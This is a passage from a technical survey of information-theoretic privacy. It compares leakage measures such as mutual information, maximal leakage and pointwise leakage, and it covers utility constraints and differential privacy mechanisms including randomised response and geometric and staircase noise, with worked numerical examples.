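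Their numerical case shows how far rate and leakage can drift apart. Let Y be a public measurement such as weight and S a private one such as blood pressure. Both follow normal distributions, with correlation ρ, and the mechanism sees only Y. The distortion is the mean squared error that remains in Y after the user has made the best estimate from Z. For a given variance the normal distribution has the greatest entropy, so adding normal noise to Y leaves the most uncertainty. With σ² for the variance of Y, the rate and the leakage are

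R = ½ log(σ²/D) and L = ½ log(1/[1 − ρ² + ρ²D/σ²]).

The expression in square brackets is the share of the variance of S that the user still cannot explain. The part 1 − ρ² is unrelated to Y and stays hidden whatever the publisher does. The rest is proportional to D.

When ρ² = ½, adding noise with a third of the variance of Y gives D = σ²/4, a rate of 1 bit and a leakage of 0.34 bits. Reducing D to σ²/16 doubles the rate to 2 bits but raises the leakage only to 0.46 bits. With exact publication, the rate is infinite because a real number has infinitely many digits, but the leakage is only 0.5 bits.

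### Leakage as an adversary's gain

The database theory kept the rate, although a publisher of data rarely needs to save bits. It also measured uncertainty per row, averaged over a very large table. In 2012, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz dropped both features. They considered a single release about one private variable S and started from an adversary whose belief about S is a probability distribution q. The adversary incurs a penalty C(S,q) when S is revealed.

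Before the release, the lowest expected penalty is

c₀ = min over q of E[C(S,q)].

After seeing Z = z, the adversary chooses again, now using the probabilities of S given z, and the lowest expected penalty becomes c(z). Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz define the leakage as the adversary's average gain from the release, c₀ − E[c(Z)].

Any penalty can go into this definition. They chose the logarithmic penalty already described, C(S,q) = −log q(S), also known as **log-loss**. Its expected value splits into two parts:

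E[−log q(S)] = H(S) + D(P‖q),

where P is the true distribution of S. The divergence is zero when q = P and positive otherwise, so the adversary does best by believing the true probabilities, and c₀ = H(S). The same argument after the release gives c(z) = H(S|Z=z). Averaging over z and subtracting,

gain = H(S) − H(S|Z) = I(S;Z).

In the film example, the service gains its 0.066 bits only if it correctly updates its probabilities for a viewer's party to (0.65, 0.35). If it ignored the noise and used (0.8, 0.2), its average loss would be 1.022 bits, more than the 1 bit it would lose with no report.

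One technical argument for log-loss is that, for a variable with three or more values, it is the only smooth penalty that rewards reporting beliefs honestly and depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz also point out that log-loss connects the problem to compression, since minimising I(S;Z) within a distortion budget is a "modified rate-distortion problem". The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for computing R(D), can be adapted to it.

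In one important case the modification disappears. Suppose Y is a function of S and the mechanism sees only Y. For instance, S could be a whole database and Y the number of people in it who have some illness. Because S determines Y,

I(S;Z) = I(S,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(S;Z|Y).

The last term is zero because Z depends on S only through Y. The leakage about the entire database therefore equals I(Y;Z), and the best noisy count is the one that compresses the count best.

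Later work also changed the utility measure. In *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder replaced distortion with the mutual information I(Y;Z). This leads to the same optimisation as the privacy funnel, which is related to a compression method called the information bottleneck.

### Where the correspondence stops

| Compression | Private release | Difference |
|---|---|---|
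| Rate, in bits per symbol | Leakage, I(S;Z) | The rate counts information about all the data, leakage only information about S |
| Distortion | Utility loss | None, if a cost d(y,z) defines the loss |
| Codebook for long sequences | Mechanism P(Z\|W) | A codebook needs many symbols at once, a mechanism can run on one record |

The third row matters because the probabilities P(Z|Y) play different roles in compression and private release. A codebook for a single fair bit has either one entry, with a 50% error rate, or two, with no errors, so no code can store that bit in half a bit. Codebooks for long sequences can approach an 11% error rate at half a bit per source bit, and P(Z|Y) is used to calculate this limit. In a private release, an app can apply the same probabilities directly by reversing one person's answer with probability 0.11, and that single release leaks half a bit.

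Shannon's coding theorem shows that R(D) is a number of bits that someone has to store, whatever one thinks of mutual information as a concept. The privacy version has no theorem that gives I(S;Z) a comparable practical meaning. The database theory does have a coding theorem, but it establishes which levels of equivocation a publisher can reach, not what an attacker can do at a given level. For a single release, the justification for I(S;Z) has to come from a model of the adversary. The derivation from log-loss supplies such a model, provided that log-loss is what the adversary cares about. An insurer deciding whether to refuse a customer, or a thief guessing a PIN, faces a different penalty.

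*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) answers part of this objection. It proves that for any bounded penalty, the adversary's gain is at most an explicit function of I(S;Z). A bound of this kind takes only a few steps to derive when the penalty lies between 0 and 1:

1. Compare the adversary's best belief before the release with the best belief after seeing z. Under the original probabilities of S, the earlier belief does at least as well.
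2. Moving to the updated probabilities changes the expected penalty of each belief by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The later belief can therefore be ahead by at most twice that distance.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation distance to √(D/2), where D is here the divergence from the updated distribution to the original one, in nats.
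4. Averaging over z gives a gain of at most √(2·I(S;Z)), with the mutual information also in nats.

This bound is useful when leakage is small. A release that leaks 0.01 bits (0.0069 nats) can lower an adversary's error rate by at most 12 percentage points, whatever the number of possible secrets. If the secret is a fair bit, the error rate starts at 50% and the bound keeps it from falling below 38%, while the exact formula gives a limit of 44%. The general bound is uninformative for larger leakage. At half a bit, it allows the same 50% error rate to fall by 83 points. A small I(S;Z) therefore protects against every bounded penalty on average, but a moderate one has a clear meaning only for log-loss or after a separate calculation.

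### Long databases and stricter promises

The single-row formula also depends on how the publisher states the utility requirement. Kalantari, Kosut and Sankar (2017), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy with General Distortion Constraints*, compare two kinds of mechanism for releasing a database of n independent rows. A memoryless mechanism applies the same randomised rule to each row separately, while a general mechanism can use the whole database to produce the release. Leakage is the mutual information between all the private entries and the whole release, divided by n.

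If the requirement limits only the average distortion, a mechanism that uses the whole database can do no better than a memoryless one, which processes each row separately. Because private entries in different rows are independent, the total leakage is at least the sum of the leakages from the individual rows. A row with distortion Dᵢ leaks at least L(Dᵢ). Since L is convex, the average of these values is at least L at the average distortion. A memoryless mechanism achieves this bound.

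However, users may want more than a good average. A hospital might require a probability of at most t that more than 11% of the entries in the table it receives are wrong. Under a memoryless mechanism, the law of large numbers implies that the share of wrong entries in a long table is likely to be near its expected value. The probability of exceeding 11% is then close to zero or close to one, so tolerating occasional failures does not lower the least leakage per row, which is L(0.11) for every t strictly between 0 and 1.

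A general mechanism can use the permission by publishing a table unrelated to the data with probability t, and otherwise applying the best rule for 11% error to every row. Kalantari and colleagues prove that this is optimal for long databases, where the least leakage is (1 − t)·L(0.11). For the correlated bits with both variables visible, L(0.11) is 0.26 bits, so with t = 0.1 the leakage falls to 0.23 bits.

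The same idea applies when the requirement sets several error thresholds. Suppose the share of errors may exceed 11% with probability at most one half, and 20% with probability at most one tenth. The best general mechanism uses an 11% error level half the time and a 20% level four tenths of the time, and publishes an unrelated table in the remaining tenth. With L(0.20) = 0.12 bits, the average leakage is 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.18 bits. A memoryless mechanism has to meet the strictest threshold and leaks 0.26 bits. If the requirement instead limits the average of an increasing function of the distortion, Kalantari and colleagues show that memoryless mechanisms remain optimal whenever that function is convex, meaning that each additional error raises it by at least as much as the one before.

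General mechanisms reduce leakage as defined, but the people in the database may not value the reduction. In the first example, nine tables out of ten leak as much per row as they would under the memoryless rule, so a person whose record is in one of them is no better protected. The average falls only because the tenth table contains no information.

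## How leakage and utility loss are measured

So far we have mostly measured leakage by mutual information and utility loss by average distortion. Other leakage measures describe different adversaries, and other measures of utility loss describe different recipients. The choice of measures can change which mechanism is best.

### Leakage as a change in belief

Most leakage measures start from one ratio,

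r(s,z) = P(s|z)/P(s),

the factor by which release z multiplies the probability of the private value s. If Z is independent of S, this ratio is always 1. The measures differ in how they summarise departures from 1.

Mutual information is the average of log r over the pairs (s,z) that occur. If it is small, the log-loss adversary described earlier can gain only a little on average.

**Total variation leakage** is the average distance between the updated and the original distribution of S:

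T(S;Z) = Σ P(z) TV(P(S|z), P(S)).

Total variation distance suits an adversary whose reward lies between 0 and 1, such as one point for a correct guess. This distance appeared twice in the earlier argument for bounded penalties, but once is enough, because only the action chosen after the release has to be compared under both distributions. The average gain is therefore at most T. If T is 0.01, the release raises the adversary's chance of correctly guessing any feature of S by at most one percentage point. By Pinsker's inequality, the average gain is also at most √(I(S;Z)/2), with I in nats, which is half the general bound derived earlier.

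**Chi-squared leakage** averages the ratio itself:

χ²(S;Z) = Σ P(s,z) r(s,z) − 1.

Chi-squared leakage assumes an adversary who estimates a number and is scored by squared error. The maximal correlation between S and Z is the largest correlation between any numerical function of S and any numerical function of Z. *Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the square of the maximal correlation limits the share of variance that Z can explain in any function of S. Chi-squared leakage is never smaller than that square, so if the leakage is 0.01, Z can explain at most 1% of the variance of any function of S.

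*Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Liao, Kosut and colleagues, 2018) defines a general family of leakage measures from f-divergences, which average a convex function f of a ratio of probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon leakage in the no-free-lunch theorem for federated learning is also based on an f-divergence.

### Guessing a secret in one try

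A thief with a stolen bank card cares only about whether the next PIN works. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define **maximal leakage** for an adversary of this kind. The adversary wants some feature U of the private data, possibly one that also depends on chance, and can check whether a guess is right. The data holder does not know which feature it is. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the release can multiply the chance of a correct guess, over all possible features. It has a short formula:

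L(S→Z) = log Σ max P(z|s),

where the sum runs over releases and the maximum over private values that can occur.

In the film example, each of the two noisy reports has probability 0.65 for people in one party and 0.35 for people in the other. The maximal leakage is log₂(0.65 + 0.65) = 0.38 bits, which matches the 1.3-fold rise in correct guesses about party, from 50% to 65%. If the leakage about a random four-digit PIN is 2 bits, a thief's chance of guessing it rises at most fourfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500. Issa and colleagues prove that the same limit on the factor holds if the adversary has several attempts, needs only an approximate answer, or chooses the feature after seeing the release.

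The formula does not depend on how common each private value is. Suppose three quarters of viewers belong to one party, while the reports still split 65 to 35. Always guessing the majority party is right 75% of the time, and seeing the report cannot improve on that, because the majority party remains more likely whatever the report. Maximal leakage is still 0.38 bits because the report may make other features easier to guess. If some habit divides the majority party into three equal groups, each of the four resulting groups contains a quarter of the viewers. The chance of guessing a viewer's group then rises from 25% to 32.5%, again by a factor of 1.3. Issa and colleagues use this kind of division, which they call shattering, to prove that some feature always reaches the limit.

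They also argue that mutual information can rank mechanisms in the wrong order. Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit key. The first mechanism publishes the key if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise publishes the number 1. It leaks 8.2 bits of mutual information and reveals the entire key one time in eight. The second mechanism always publishes the first nine bits of the key. It leaks 9 bits of mutual information, but an adversary can guess the remaining bits with a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁵. Maximal leakage is 61 bits for the first mechanism and 9 bits for the second.

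Maximal leakage L is never below the mutual information I(S;Z), so a bound on L also bounds I(S;Z). However, L can exceed any fixed multiple of I(S;Z). Maximal leakage is a convenient constraint because 2^L is a convex function of the mechanism, so bounding L gives a convex feasible set.

### Between a belief and a guess

Liao and colleagues connect log-loss and one-try guessing through a parameter α between 1 and infinity. The adversary gives probability q to the true value and pays the **α-loss**

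[α/(α−1)] × (1 − q^((α−1)/α)).

As α approaches 1, α-loss becomes log-loss, and as α grows without limit, it becomes 1 − q, the probability of a wrong guess. The adversary minimises expected loss by raising each updated probability to the power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a film report leaves the probabilities of the two parties at 65% and 35%, an adversary with α = 2 should state 78% and 22%. At infinite α, the adversary should assign probability 1 to the likelier party.

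The family has two versions: **α-leakage** measures what the adversary gains about S itself, and **maximal α-leakage** takes the feature of S that gains most. Maximal α-leakage equals mutual information at α = 1 and maximal leakage at infinite α. For α above 1 it is

max over P′ of [α/(α−1)] log Σ_z [Σ_s P′(s) P(z|s)^α]^(1/α),

where P′ runs over all distributions on the possible private values. A value of ℓ bits guarantees that the adversary's expected score, the average of q^((α−1)/α), rises by a factor of at most 2^(ℓ(α−1)/α), whichever feature is the target.

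This number never falls as α rises, but it can jump at α = 1. As α falls towards 1, it approaches the largest mutual information that any distribution of S could produce, while at α = 1 it is the mutual information under the true distribution of S.

Intermediate values of α are harder to interpret than the extremes. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) gives one interpretation based on guesswork, the number of guesses an adversary needs. A data holder still has to decide which α describes a real attacker.

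### One secret in a thousand

Let S be uniform over 2²⁰ values, about a million. A mechanism publishes S with probability 0.001 and otherwise publishes a blank.

The mutual information is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 bits. For maximal leakage, each of the 2²⁰ possible disclosures contributes 0.001 to the sum and the blank contributes 0.999, so

L = log₂(1,048.6 + 0.999) = 10.04 bits.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, keep the same guessing adversary but measure the gain separately for each release:

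ℓ(S→z) = log max_s r(s,z).

This **pointwise maximal leakage** is 20 bits when S appears and zero when the release is blank. Averaging 2^ℓ over releases and taking the logarithm gives maximal leakage. Saeidian and colleagues prove that the same formula covers every adversary with a non-negative reward. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) notes that these rewards can describe attacks such as reconstructing a database or finding out whether someone is in it.

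All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.02-bit figure is the average reduction in uncertainty per person. The 10-bit figure reflects the rise in a thief's chance of success, judged before the thief sees the release, from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The 20-bit figure is the leakage for a person whose secret the release has fully revealed.

Always publishing the first ten bits of S also has a maximal leakage of 10 bits. A thief again succeeds about one time in a thousand, but everyone loses half, and only half, of their secrecy. The mutual information is 10 bits, five hundred times that of the rare disclosure.

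| Measure | Noisy film report | Rare disclosure | What a small value limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation leakage | 0.15 | 0.001 | Average rise in any success rate |
| Mutual information | 0.07 bits | 0.02 bits | Average fall in log-loss |
| Chi-squared leakage | 0.09 | 1,049 | Variance explained in any function of S |
| Maximal α-leakage, α = 2 | 0.12 bits | 2.03 bits | Rise in the average score √q |
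| Maximal leakage | 0.38 bits | 10.04 bits | Factor on any success rate, before the release |
| Largest pointwise leakage | 0.38 bits | 20 bits | Factor on any success rate, after any release |

The film report leaks more by the first two measures and less by the other four. Its chi-squared leakage is large because this measure adds up the shares of variance that the release explains across 2²⁰ − 1 uncorrelated functions of S. The release explains only 0.1% of the variance of each, so no single function of S is easy to estimate despite the large total.

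Issa and colleagues state that their model allows a release that reveals everything, as long as it is rare enough. They had in mind side channels such as keystroke timing, where averaging over many releases is reasonable. Saeidian and colleagues consider an average insufficient where privacy requirements are strict, as in healthcare, and propose limiting pointwise leakage to ε either for every release or with probability at least 1 − δ.

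If a leakage bound is allowed to fail with probability δ, it can fail more often once the recipient processes the release. Let S be a, b, c or d with equal probability. When S is c or d, the mechanism publishes its value a third of the time, and in every other case it publishes a blank. A blank leaks 0.26 bits, and only one release in six leaks more. Suppose the recipient then relabels "c" as heads and "d" as tails, and tosses a fair coin for each blank. Heads and tails each leak 0.42 bits, so every release now exceeds 0.26 bits, although the recipient has only discarded information. Saeidian and colleagues fix this with a guarantee that covers any result a recipient can compute from the release, provided that result has probability at least δ.

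### Limits that hold for every record

A limit on average distortion lets a mechanism concentrate its errors on rare records. In the earlier table with 5% of people in category C, the best mechanism changed every C entry and still met its budget. A **hard distortion** limit requires d(y,z) ≤ D with probability 1, so the same bound applies to every record.

Liao and colleagues solve this problem when all the data are private, so that S = Y. Write B(y) for the set of releases within distance D of y. Let q* be the largest number such that some distribution Q over releases gives every set B(y) a probability of at least q*. For every α above 1, the smallest possible maximal α-leakage is

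log(1/q*),

and the best mechanism draws Z from Q, restricted to B(y). Neither the result nor the mechanism depends on α or on how common the records are.

For maximal leakage, the proof starts with any mechanism that respects the limit. Its leakage is log M, where M is the sum over releases z of the largest probability max_y P(z|y). Dividing each of these maxima by M gives a distribution over releases. This distribution assigns at least 1/M to every B(y), because the mechanism always publishes something in B(y) when the data are y. So 1/M is at most q*, and the leakage is at least log(1/q*). To attain this bound, a mechanism can draw Z from the best Q restricted to B(y). Each release then has a probability of at most Q(z)/q*, so M is at most 1/q* and the leakage is at most log(1/q*).

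Suppose a hospital publishes a table of nine test results and is allowed to misstate the number of positives by at most two. The best mechanism publishes one fixed table with two positives if the true number is between 0 and 4, and another fixed table with seven positives otherwise. It leaks 1 bit and uses no randomness. A single table cannot cover every case, because no number of positives is within two of both zero and five.

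Suppose the hospital may change at most one of the nine entries. Each of the 512 possible tables then has ten acceptable releases. The best mechanism picks one of the ten at random and leaks log₂(512/10) = 5.68 bits. If the entries are independent fair bits, 5.68 bits is also the least possible mutual information under this limit. Allowing one error on average would reduce that minimum to 4.47 bits, which is 1.2 bits less.

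At α = 1, the best mechanism instead minimises the average of log(1/Q(B(Y))), so it depends on the distribution of the data. If only part of the data is private, Liao and colleagues give a lower bound on α-leakage, which a mechanism attains only under further conditions.

### Log-loss and estimation error

If the recipient wants probabilities instead of a single answer, utility loss can be measured by the lowest expected log-loss for Y, which is H(Y|Z). An upper limit on this loss is equivalent to a lower limit on I(Y;Z). The measure does not depend on how the values of Z are labelled, so an app that always reverses the film rating has an error rate of 100% but a log-loss of zero. A recipient who takes the reversed rating at face value would not benefit from the low log-loss.

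Estimation error can measure both leakage and utility loss. Asoodeh and colleagues maximise the recipient's probability of guessing Y while limiting the adversary's probability of guessing S. They prove that the trade-off curve consists of straight segments. If S and Y are both binary, an optimal mechanism changes only one of the two values of Y.

Their formula gives a surprising result when the film survey is slightly uneven. Suppose 60% of viewers belong to party 1, and a viewer's rating still matches their party 80% of the time. The app leaves every 0 alone and changes half of the 1s to 0. The service now guesses the film rating correctly 72% of the time, up from 56% without a report. It still guesses the party correctly exactly 60% of the time, the same as without a report, so privacy is perfect by this measure.

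The guessing rate can stay unchanged even when reports reveal information about viewers' parties. For viewers who report a 1, the probability of belonging to party 1 rises from 60% to 86%. For the others it falls to 50%, and the two effects cancel in the guessing rate. Mutual information is 0.09 bits and maximal leakage is 0.38 bits. Asoodeh and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when all private values are equally likely, because an unchanged guessing rate then implies that the report is independent of the private value.

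For continuous data, leakage and utility loss can both be measured by mean squared error, and the release can be the useful data Y plus normal noise. Suppose Y and the private data S are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the release may explain at most a share ε of the variance of any function of S. The smallest share of Y's variance left unexplained is then 1 − ε/ρ². For example, if ρ² = ½ and ε = 10%, the release can explain at most 20% of the variance of Y.

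### When nobody knows the task

All of these losses assume that the data holder knows what the recipient wants. Liu and Wang (2020), in *Robust Privatization with Non-Specific Tasks and the Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoff*, instead require a minimum amount of information about each of several possible tasks and minimise I(S;Z) under these requirements. Their main result assumes that the data consists of independent components, that the private part is a function of each component separately, and that each task needs some subset of the components.

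They prove that the data holder can process each component separately without any loss, even if the tasks overlap. For one component Y with private part S, the chain rule gives

I(Y;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(Y;Z|S) ≤ I(S;Z) + H(Y|S).

The leakage is therefore at least I(Y;Z) − H(Y|S), and Liu and Wang construct a mechanism that achieves this bound. The first H(Y|S) bits about the component leak no private information, and each further useful bit leaks one private bit. Dividing the information among the components is then a linear program.

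In their example, there are five components of 10 bits each, 8 of which are private, and every task needs three components. The other 2 bits of each component can be released without leakage, so any task gets 6 useful bits even when no leakage is allowed. Suppose the data holder accepts 10 bits of leakage and spreads it evenly over the components it plans for. If it plans for the actual task, that task gets 16 useful bits. If it plans for a task that shares only one component with the actual one, the actual task gets 9.3. If it plans for a set of five tasks that covers the components evenly, the actual task gets 12, whichever of the five it is.

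The robust choice is therefore 4 bits worse than a correct guess and almost 3 bits better than a bad one. The independence assumption limits where this applies, since components such as postcode and income usually carry information about each other.

### One error budget, three best mechanisms

Liao and colleagues also examine average distortion for a private bit that is 1 for 40% of people. In one case, the released bit is allowed to be wrong 20% of the time. As α grows, the best mechanism moves towards changing only the rarer value. The table gives the best mechanisms at the two ends of the range of α, and the mechanism that minimises the largest pointwise leakage.

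| Leakage minimised | Share of 1s changed | Share of 0s changed | Mutual information | Maximal leakage | Largest pointwise leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1/3 | 1/9 | **0.25 bits** | 0.64 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 1/2 | 0 | 0.32 bits | **0.58 bits** | 1.32 bits |
| Largest pointwise leakage | 0 | 1/3 | 0.42 bits | 0.74 bits | **0.74 bits** |

If 1 stands for an illness, minimising maximal leakage gives half of the patients a false negative and reveals the other half's illness with certainty, since every reported 1 is true. Minimising the largest pointwise leakage instead reports healthy people as ill until only two thirds of the reported cases are genuine. All three mechanisms have the same error rate, and an adversary who guesses the bit is right 80% of the time under each.

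### Worst-case utility under pointwise leakage

A pointwise limit also suits a strict utility guarantee. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Grosse, Saeidian and Oechtering, 2023) finds the best mechanisms under pointwise limits for a class of convex utility functions. *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Song and Oechtering, 2026) maximises the lowest utility that can occur. This requires giving some releases zero probability for some private values, which differential privacy forbids if those releases are possible for any other private value.

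For each private value, they rank the M possible releases from 1, the worst, to M, the best. Their "utility-safe" mechanism fixes a threshold h, rules out every release ranked below h for the value at hand, and chooses among the remaining M − h + 1 releases with equal probability. A recipient who sees z learns which private values could have produced it and nothing more, because the relative odds of those values stay the same. The pointwise leakage is

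ℓ(S→z) = log(1/total probability of the values that allow z).

The mechanism is Liao and colleagues' rule with a uniform Q. Song and Oechtering prove that it minimises the maximum pointwise leakage for its threshold, provided that the holder must use every release that is acceptable for at least one private value.

Without that proviso, dropping a release can help. Let S be a with probability 80%, and b or c with probability 10% each. Of three possible releases, a rules out release 3, b rules out release 1, and c rules out release 2. Under the utility-safe mechanism, release 3 can come only from b or c, so it leaks log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. If the holder instead drops release 3, sends b to release 2 and c to release 1, and splits a evenly between them, the largest pointwise leakage falls to 1 bit with the same worst-case rank. With these values and releases, Song and Oechtering find that the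 utility-safe mechanism is optimal if b and c together have a probability of at least one half. Under maximal leakage, the utility-safe mechanism leaks less than the alternative, at 0.58 bits compared with 1 bit.

Another test of the mechanism uses a count between 0 and 6, with all seven values equally likely. The loss is essentially the squared error, plus 1 for an undercount. The worst possible loss is 37 when the leakage limit is low, and it falls to 17 at a limit of 1.22 bits and to 5 at 1.81 bits. Two standard mechanisms that give every release a positive probability showed no improvement in the simulations.

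Song and Oechtering say their mechanism is rarely suboptimal, and associate those cases with distributions concentrated on one value. But it is also suboptimal in their own counting test, where the distribution is uniform. Publishing 1 for true counts of 0 to 2, and 4 for counts of 3 to 6, also leaks at most 1.22 bits, but has a worst loss of 5, compared with 17 for their mechanism. A limit of 1.81 bits allows three groups, with 1 published for counts of 0 and 1, 3 for counts of 2 and 3, and 5 for the rest. The worst loss is then 2, compared with 5 for their mechanism. Like the hospital's two fixed tables, these rules use few releases and no randomness.

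The three-group rule is not best for recipients who need the exact count, since it gives them that count 43% of the time. Randomised response publishes the true count with a fixed probability and a random wrong value otherwise. At the same limit of 1.81 bits, it gives the exact count 50% of the time, which is the most any mechanism can achieve, but it sometimes publishes 0 when the true count is 6.

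## Differential privacy as the constraint

Differential privacy limits how far one person's data can change the probability of any release. The definition has a central and a local version, depending on who adds the noise.

In **central differential privacy**, people hand their data to a trusted holder, such as a statistical office, which randomises what it publishes. The observed data W are then a whole database with one row per person, and two databases are neighbours if they differ in only one person's row. For every pair of neighbours w and w′, and every set B of possible releases, the mechanism must satisfy

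P(Z in B | w) ≤ e^ε P(Z in B | w′).

In **local differential privacy**, people randomise their own data before anyone else sees them. W is then a single record, and the inequality must hold for any two records a person might have. The film app's two-coin rule works this way. The report is three times as likely to be "liked" for someone who liked the film as for someone who didn't, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

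Either version fits the leakage slot of the constrained problem:

minimise E[d(Y,Z)] over all P(Z|W), subject to P(z|w) ≤ e^ε P(z|w′) for every release z and all neighbours w and w′.

A differential privacy bound depends only on the mechanism, which the holder controls, and not on how common each value of the data is. Calculating I(S;Z) requires the distribution of S, so a holder who has that distribution wrong can break a mutual-information bound without noticing. Under differential privacy, the distribution still affects the objective, and therefore which mechanism is best.

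By Bayes' rule, a locally private report changes anyone's odds between two possible records by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever they believed beforehand. The same limit applies to any attribute s correlated with the record, because P(z|s), the probability of report z given s, is an average of P(z|w) over records w. The film report can therefore shift the odds on a viewer's party by a factor of at most 3. The actual factor is 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, but the app can calculate it only if it knows how party and taste are related.

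*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) gives the same limit on the odds for one person's secret in the central version, provided that people's records are independent. If ten members of a household always catch an infection together, one person's status determines ten rows, and the odds can change by a factor of e^(10ε).

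### Randomised response for one bit

Suppose the record is a single bit that is both private and useful. Stanley Warner proposed **randomised response** in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. Each person reports the true bit with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite bit otherwise. The ratio of these probabilities is e^ε, the largest that ε-differential privacy allows.

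No locally private mechanism does better, and the proof is short. Take any other mechanism and one of its releases, z, which has probability a if the bit is 0 and b if it is 1. Because neither number exceeds e^ε times the other, there are non-negative numbers u and v for which

a = u·e^ε + v and b = u + v·e^ε.

Suppose someone who sees only the randomised response publishes z with probability u(1 + e^ε) after a report of 0, and v(1 + e^ε) after a report of 1. Then z has probabilities a and b. Doing the same for every release reproduces the mechanism, so any other mechanism is randomised response followed by processing. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) conclude in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* that randomised response is optimal for one bit at every ε, under any measure of utility that processing cannot increase.

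In randomised response with ε = 1, each person tells the truth with probability 0.731 and lies with probability 0.269. If the true answer is equally likely to be yes or no, each response leaks 1 − h(0.269) = 0.16 bits about it, where h is the binary entropy function.

| ε | Chance of a true answer | Leakage about a fair bit | Leakage if 90% of people have a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 bits | 0.001 bits |
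| 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.47 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 bits | 0.43 bits |

The mutual information changes with the population even though the mechanism and ε stay the same. In the 90% population at ε = 1, a recipient makes the fewest errors by ignoring the report and always guessing 0, which is wrong 10% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, since ignoring a report is one way of processing it.

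### Publishing a count

Suppose a trusted holder wants to publish how many of n people have some illness. One person can change the count by at most 1. The **geometric mechanism** adds a random whole number k, which has probability

[(1 − a)/(1 + a)] × a^|k|, where a = e^(−ε).

The probabilities of neighbouring values of k differ by a factor of e^ε, which the definition allows. At ε = 1, the published count is exact 46% of the time and within one of the true count 80% of the time, however large the database is.

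The local version is far less accurate. If 10,000 people each use randomised response at ε = 1 and the recipient corrects for the average effect of the false answers, the noise in the estimated count has a standard deviation of 96 people, compared with 1.4 under the geometric mechanism.

Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, prove that the geometric mechanism can be optimal for every user of a count at once. Users may have any prior beliefs about the count and any loss that never falls as the error grows. By reinterpreting the mechanism's output, each user can achieve the lowest expected loss possible under the same privacy constraint.

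Suppose a user knows that a count over five people is either 0 or 5, with equal probability, and needs the exact number. At ε = 1, the noisy count is wrong 54% of the time. If the user instead reads 3 or more as 5 and anything lower as 0, the error rate falls to 3.6%.

The proof starts from a linear program for each user, with the same privacy constraints but a different objective. An optimal mechanism therefore lies at a corner of the shared feasible set, where many of the privacy constraints hold with equality. Ghosh and colleagues show that an optimal corner has a particular pattern of equalities, and that merging runs of consecutive outputs from the geometric mechanism produces this pattern.

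*Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (2010) extends this universality to users who minimise their worst-case loss, but *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms* (2010) rules it out for queries more general than a single count. Even for one count, Ghosh and colleagues construct two users with different beliefs about which people have the illness, and prove that no mechanism is best for both.

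Geometric noise also suits only answers that lie along a line. In *Differential Privacy*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) consider which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes. One voter can change the answer from any city to any other, so all the cities are equally far apart. With ε = ln 2 and all cities equally likely, a version of the geometric mechanism lets the user guess the right city 22% of the time. Publishing the true city with probability 2/7 and each other city with probability 1/7 raises this to 29%.

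For answers on a continuous scale, the usual choice is Laplace noise, the continuous version of geometric noise. Its average size is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the answer. *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2012) proves that the best noise has a staircase-shaped density and an average size of Δe^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1). Switching from Laplace to staircase noise reduces the average size only slightly at ε = 1, from 1.00Δ to 0.96Δ, but at ε = 5 it reduces it from 0.20Δ to 0.08Δ.

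### Staircase mechanisms

For local data with k possible values, Kairouz and colleagues maximise measures of utility such as the mutual information between the record and the release. These measures are convex functions of the mechanism, so they reach their maximum at a corner of the feasible set. At such a corner, the probability of each release takes at most two values depending on the record, one e^ε times the other. Kairouz and colleagues call mechanisms with this property **staircase mechanisms**.

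Each of the k values makes a given release either more likely or less likely, so there are 2^k possible patterns. Finding the best mechanism means choosing how much weight to give each pattern, subject to the probabilities for every record adding up to 1. This is a linear program with 2^k variables, and it has an optimal solution with at most k different releases.

The binary mechanism is a simple staircase that is optimal when ε is small enough. It splits the values into two groups with probabilities as equal as possible and applies randomised response to the group. When ε is large enough, another simple staircase, randomised response on k values, is optimal. It publishes the true value with probability e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and each wrong value with equal probability.

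For example, with four equally likely age groups and ε = 0.5, the binary mechanism, which reports only a noisy "younger half" or "older half", preserves 0.044 bits of information, compared with 0.039 for randomised response over all four groups. At ε = 3, the binary mechanism preserves 0.72 bits and randomised response preserves 1.24. Kairouz and colleagues also tested 100 random distributions over six values, and the better of the two mechanisms always preserved at least 75% of the greatest possible mutual information. With twelve values, it preserved at least 65%.

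*Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms* (2025) generalises the argument for a single bit by proving that every locally private mechanism is a staircase mechanism followed by a second randomisation. *On the role of symmetry for staircase mechanisms in local differential privacy* (2026) studies staircases for continuous data, where the number of patterns is infinite.

### How much can a private mechanism leak?

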